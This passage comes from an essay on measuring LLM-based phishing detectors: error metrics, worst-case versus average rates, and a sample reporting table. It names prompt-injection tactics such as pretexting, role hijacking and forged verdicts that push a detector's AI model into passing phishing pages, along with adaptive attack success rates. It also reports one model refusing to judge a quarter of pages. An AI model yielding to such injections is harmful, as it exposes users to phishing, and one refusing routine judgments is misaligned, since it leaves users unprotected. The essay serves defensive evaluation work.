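Arp and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for test sets with too many malicious samples, and *SoK* reports it alongside precision and recall. MCC is less sensitive to prevalence than F1, but it still changes with prevalence. On a set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign pages, the detector with an FNR of 10% would have an MCC of 0.90 instead of 0.65, and an F1 of 95% instead of 62%.

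The area under the ROC curve does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a random malicious page gets a higher score than a random benign one. Much of that area comes from thresholds that produce far too many false alarms for a browser. Arp and colleagues therefore suggest measuring only the part of the curve with a tolerable FPR.

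None of these measures accounts for an attacker who looks for the detector's weakest point. Suppose 95% of phishing pages score higher than every benign page, and the remaining 5%, which all use a certain pretext, score lower than every benign page. The area under the curve is 0.95. If attackers learn about the pretext and use it on every phishing page, the area falls to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed. Any figure calculated on a fixed mix of pages has this weakness, because attackers can change the mix.

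### Average and worst case

Averaging over attacks hides the same problem. Here are invented FNRs for two detectors, each tested with the same number of pages per attack:

| Attack | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretexting | 30% | 90% |
| Role hijacking | 28% | 20% |
| Forged verdict | 32% | 15% |
| Corrupted format | 30% | 15% |
| Flooding | 30% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |
| Worst | 32% | 90% |

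Detectors A and B perform equally well against an attacker who picks one of the five attacks at random, but an attacker who has tried all five gets 32% of pages past A and 90% past B. In the main test by Koide and colleagues, the success rate of pretexting against GPT-5 under the short prompt was 18 percentage points above the overall average.

The average is still useful for estimating how many people are being harmed now. For that, a company should weight each attack by how often it occurs, and explicit manipulation seems to be rare so far. Suppose B misses 10% of ordinary phishing pages and 90% of those that use a pretext. If 1% of all phishing pages use a pretext, its FNR is 10.8%, close to the 10% it would be without them. If half did, its FNR would be 50%. If the company publishes the rate for each attack, readers can redo this calculation when the mix of attacks changes.

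Even the highest rate in such a table can be too low, because an attacker may choose a different method for each target. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calculates a 75% attack success rate against AI agents that use tools when the attacker chooses the most effective wording for each category of task. Every wording tested failed in the remaining five scenarios.

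The worst case also depends on the tester's effort. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust AI agent, based on Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. Chen and colleagues found that planted instructions copied unchanged from real websites succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When a program revised them after each failure, they succeeded 79% of the time on average across the agents. Neither study concerns phishing verdicts, but there is little reason to expect phishing detectors to be immune to repeated attempts. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the number of attempts with every attack success rate.

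A search for attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) used an automated search to attack its own defended agents, but for most combinations of model and defence, the search never had even a partial success to learn from. The paper left these runs out of its results because a failed search isn't evidence that the defence works. So "worst tested FNR" is a more accurate label than "worst-case FNR".

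### Other differences that one figure hides

A detector's FNR varies with the kind of threat. *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025) tested models on three sets of emails, and GPT-5 missed 16% of the phishing in one set, 24% in another and 72% in the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1% or less in each. But accuracy and FNR add up to 100% for every model and set, so the sets evidently contained no legitimate emails. A model that flagged every email would have had a perfect score, so we can't tell from these results how often Gemini would flag legitimate emails too.

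The age of the pages matters because blocklists add new phishing pages within days, as in the planted-page test described earlier. Old saved pages cause a different error. Dalton and colleagues cleaned two public phishing collections and removed 66% and 44% of the pages. They removed more than half of these because the title showed an error or a block, such as "404 Not Found". If a tester leaves such pages in, a detector that correctly labels them harmless appears to miss phishing.

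The model version can change results as much as an attack can. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) repeated a published experiment on detecting hate speech in which the model was identified only as GPT-4. One version of GPT-4 missed 18% of the hateful posts and another missed 59%. Results can also differ between compressed copies of the same model, which matters for extensions that run one on the user's computer. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B, distributed by different projects, revealed a secret in 15% and 58% of attacks. Of the 72 papers on language models and security reviewed in *Chasing Shadows*, 74% didn't identify the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work.

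The share of malicious pages judged also belongs in the report, since the model's own FNR leaves out the pages that never reach it.

The way a test counts unusable verdicts can change both error rates. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages. Its FPR on HTML was 23.6% when refusals counted as flags and 6.5% when the researchers excluded the refused pages. A browser that lets a page through after a refusal would have fewer false alarms and more misses than the first count suggests. The threshold rule can have a similar effect. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a comparison on phishing emails, assigns a phishing probability of 0.5 when a model's answer contains no readable confidence value. A rule of "at least 0.5" flags such an email, while a rule of "more than 0.5" misses it.

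An ordinary FNR also counts a page with three visitors the same as one with 5,000. To measure exposure, a company can count visits instead of pages:

exposure-weighted FNR = visits to malicious pages without a warning / all visits to malicious pages

In the earlier example of five missed pages that drew 5,000 visits each, the false negative rate is 5% by page and 84% when weighted by visits.

This measure takes page age into account, because it counts each visit under the verdict the user got at the time. If the browser starts blocking a page after 300 visits, those 300 count as misses and later ones don't. It is a poor measure of the model's skill, though, since missed pages may attract more visits because nobody has blocked them. It is also imprecise, because five pages determine most of the result in that example. A confidence interval therefore has to come from resampling pages, not visits.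 Outside testers usually can't calculate the measure, because only the browser's maker has the visit data.

### When one number is enough

A single number is still useful for some decisions. A developer who has just edited the prompt can use it to check quickly whether the detector got worse. A company can use it to choose between four products, and people who publish rankings can sort by it.

Accuracy is a bad choice for all three. Dalton and colleagues compare detectors by their precision at a detection rate of 90%, because users are sensitive to false alarms. This fixes the FNR at 10% and shows what share of warnings are wrong at that rate. A buyer worried about manipulation can instead fix the FPR, at 0.1% for example, and compare the FNR under attack.

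A buyer can also state how many false alarms are as bad as one missed page. If the number is 100, the detector in the opening example has a weighted error total of 100 × 100 + 999 = 10,999 in the clean run and 57,999 under attack, while doing nothing gives 100,000. Another buyer may prefer a different ratio, but the ratio is stated openly, whereas the ratio of 999 built into balanced accuracy is hidden.

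A single figure for comparing products is defensible if every product faces the same pages, attack methods and attacker budget, and if unjudged pages and unusable verdicts are counted according to their effect on a user. The difference between products should also be larger than chance could explain. In a regression test, a steady result shows only that the known attacks still fail, so the developer has to add new ones regularly. Arp and colleagues warn against tuning a detector on its own test data, which is hard to avoid when a team reruns the same test every week. A second set of pages that the team rarely uses would show whether the improvements are real.

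The number should also link to the full results. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still presents Arp and colleagues' list of ten errors as current guidance, and adds that tests need to include attackers who adapt. *JEV vs. LLMs* recommends publishing raw predictions, the counts of all four outcomes and repeated trials, although its own test ran each model only once. Evertz and colleagues ask researchers to report the exact model version and any compression.

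### A reporting table

The following table applies this advice to a hypothetical browser detector, using invented figures. Every FNR counts pages that never reached the model and pages with unusable verdicts as missed, because the browser allows both. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this detector's accuracy would be 99.88% in the clean run and 99.84% against the adaptive attacker.

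| Item | Result (95% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version 2.1, compressed to 4 bits; prompt version 14; threshold 0.5 | Red screens and pop-ups both count as flags |
| Test dates | 1–14 September 2026 | Model and prompt unchanged throughout |
| Phishing sample | 1,000 live pages from two public feeds | One per campaign, opened within 30 minutes of the report, confirmed from screenshots |
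| Benign sample | 10,000 pages from volunteers' browsing | 500 security-training sites tested separately |
| Coverage | 90.0% (88.0–91.7%) | 900 of 1,000 phishing pages reached the model |
| Clean FNR | 17.2% (15.0–19.7%) | 100 pages unjudged, 72 missed by the model |
| FNR, pretexting | 31.0% (28.2–33.9%) | One fixed message on all 1,000 pages |
| FNR, forged verdict | 28.0% (25.3–30.9%) | Same |
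| FNR, corrupted format | 25.0% (22.4–27.8%) | Same |
| FNR, role hijacking | 22.0% (19.5–24.7%) | Same |
| Worst tested FNR | 58% (51–65%) | 116 of 200 pages; up to 50 queries per page; attacker saw only the verdicts |
| Control for the worst tested FNR | 22% (17–28%) | Same 200 pages, unaltered, 50 tries each; any miss counts |
| Unusable verdicts, clean run | 1.0% (0.5–1.9%) | 9 of 900 judged pages |
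| Unusable verdicts, corrupted format | 9.0% (7.3–11.0%) | 81 of 900 judged pages |
| FPR, ordinary pages | 0.10% (0.05–0.18%) | 10 of 10,000 |
| FPR, security-training sites | 2.4% (1.4–4.1%) | 12 of 500 |
| Exposure-weighted FNR | Not measured | No visit data |
| Not tested | Cloaking, fake virus alerts, pages in languages other than English | |
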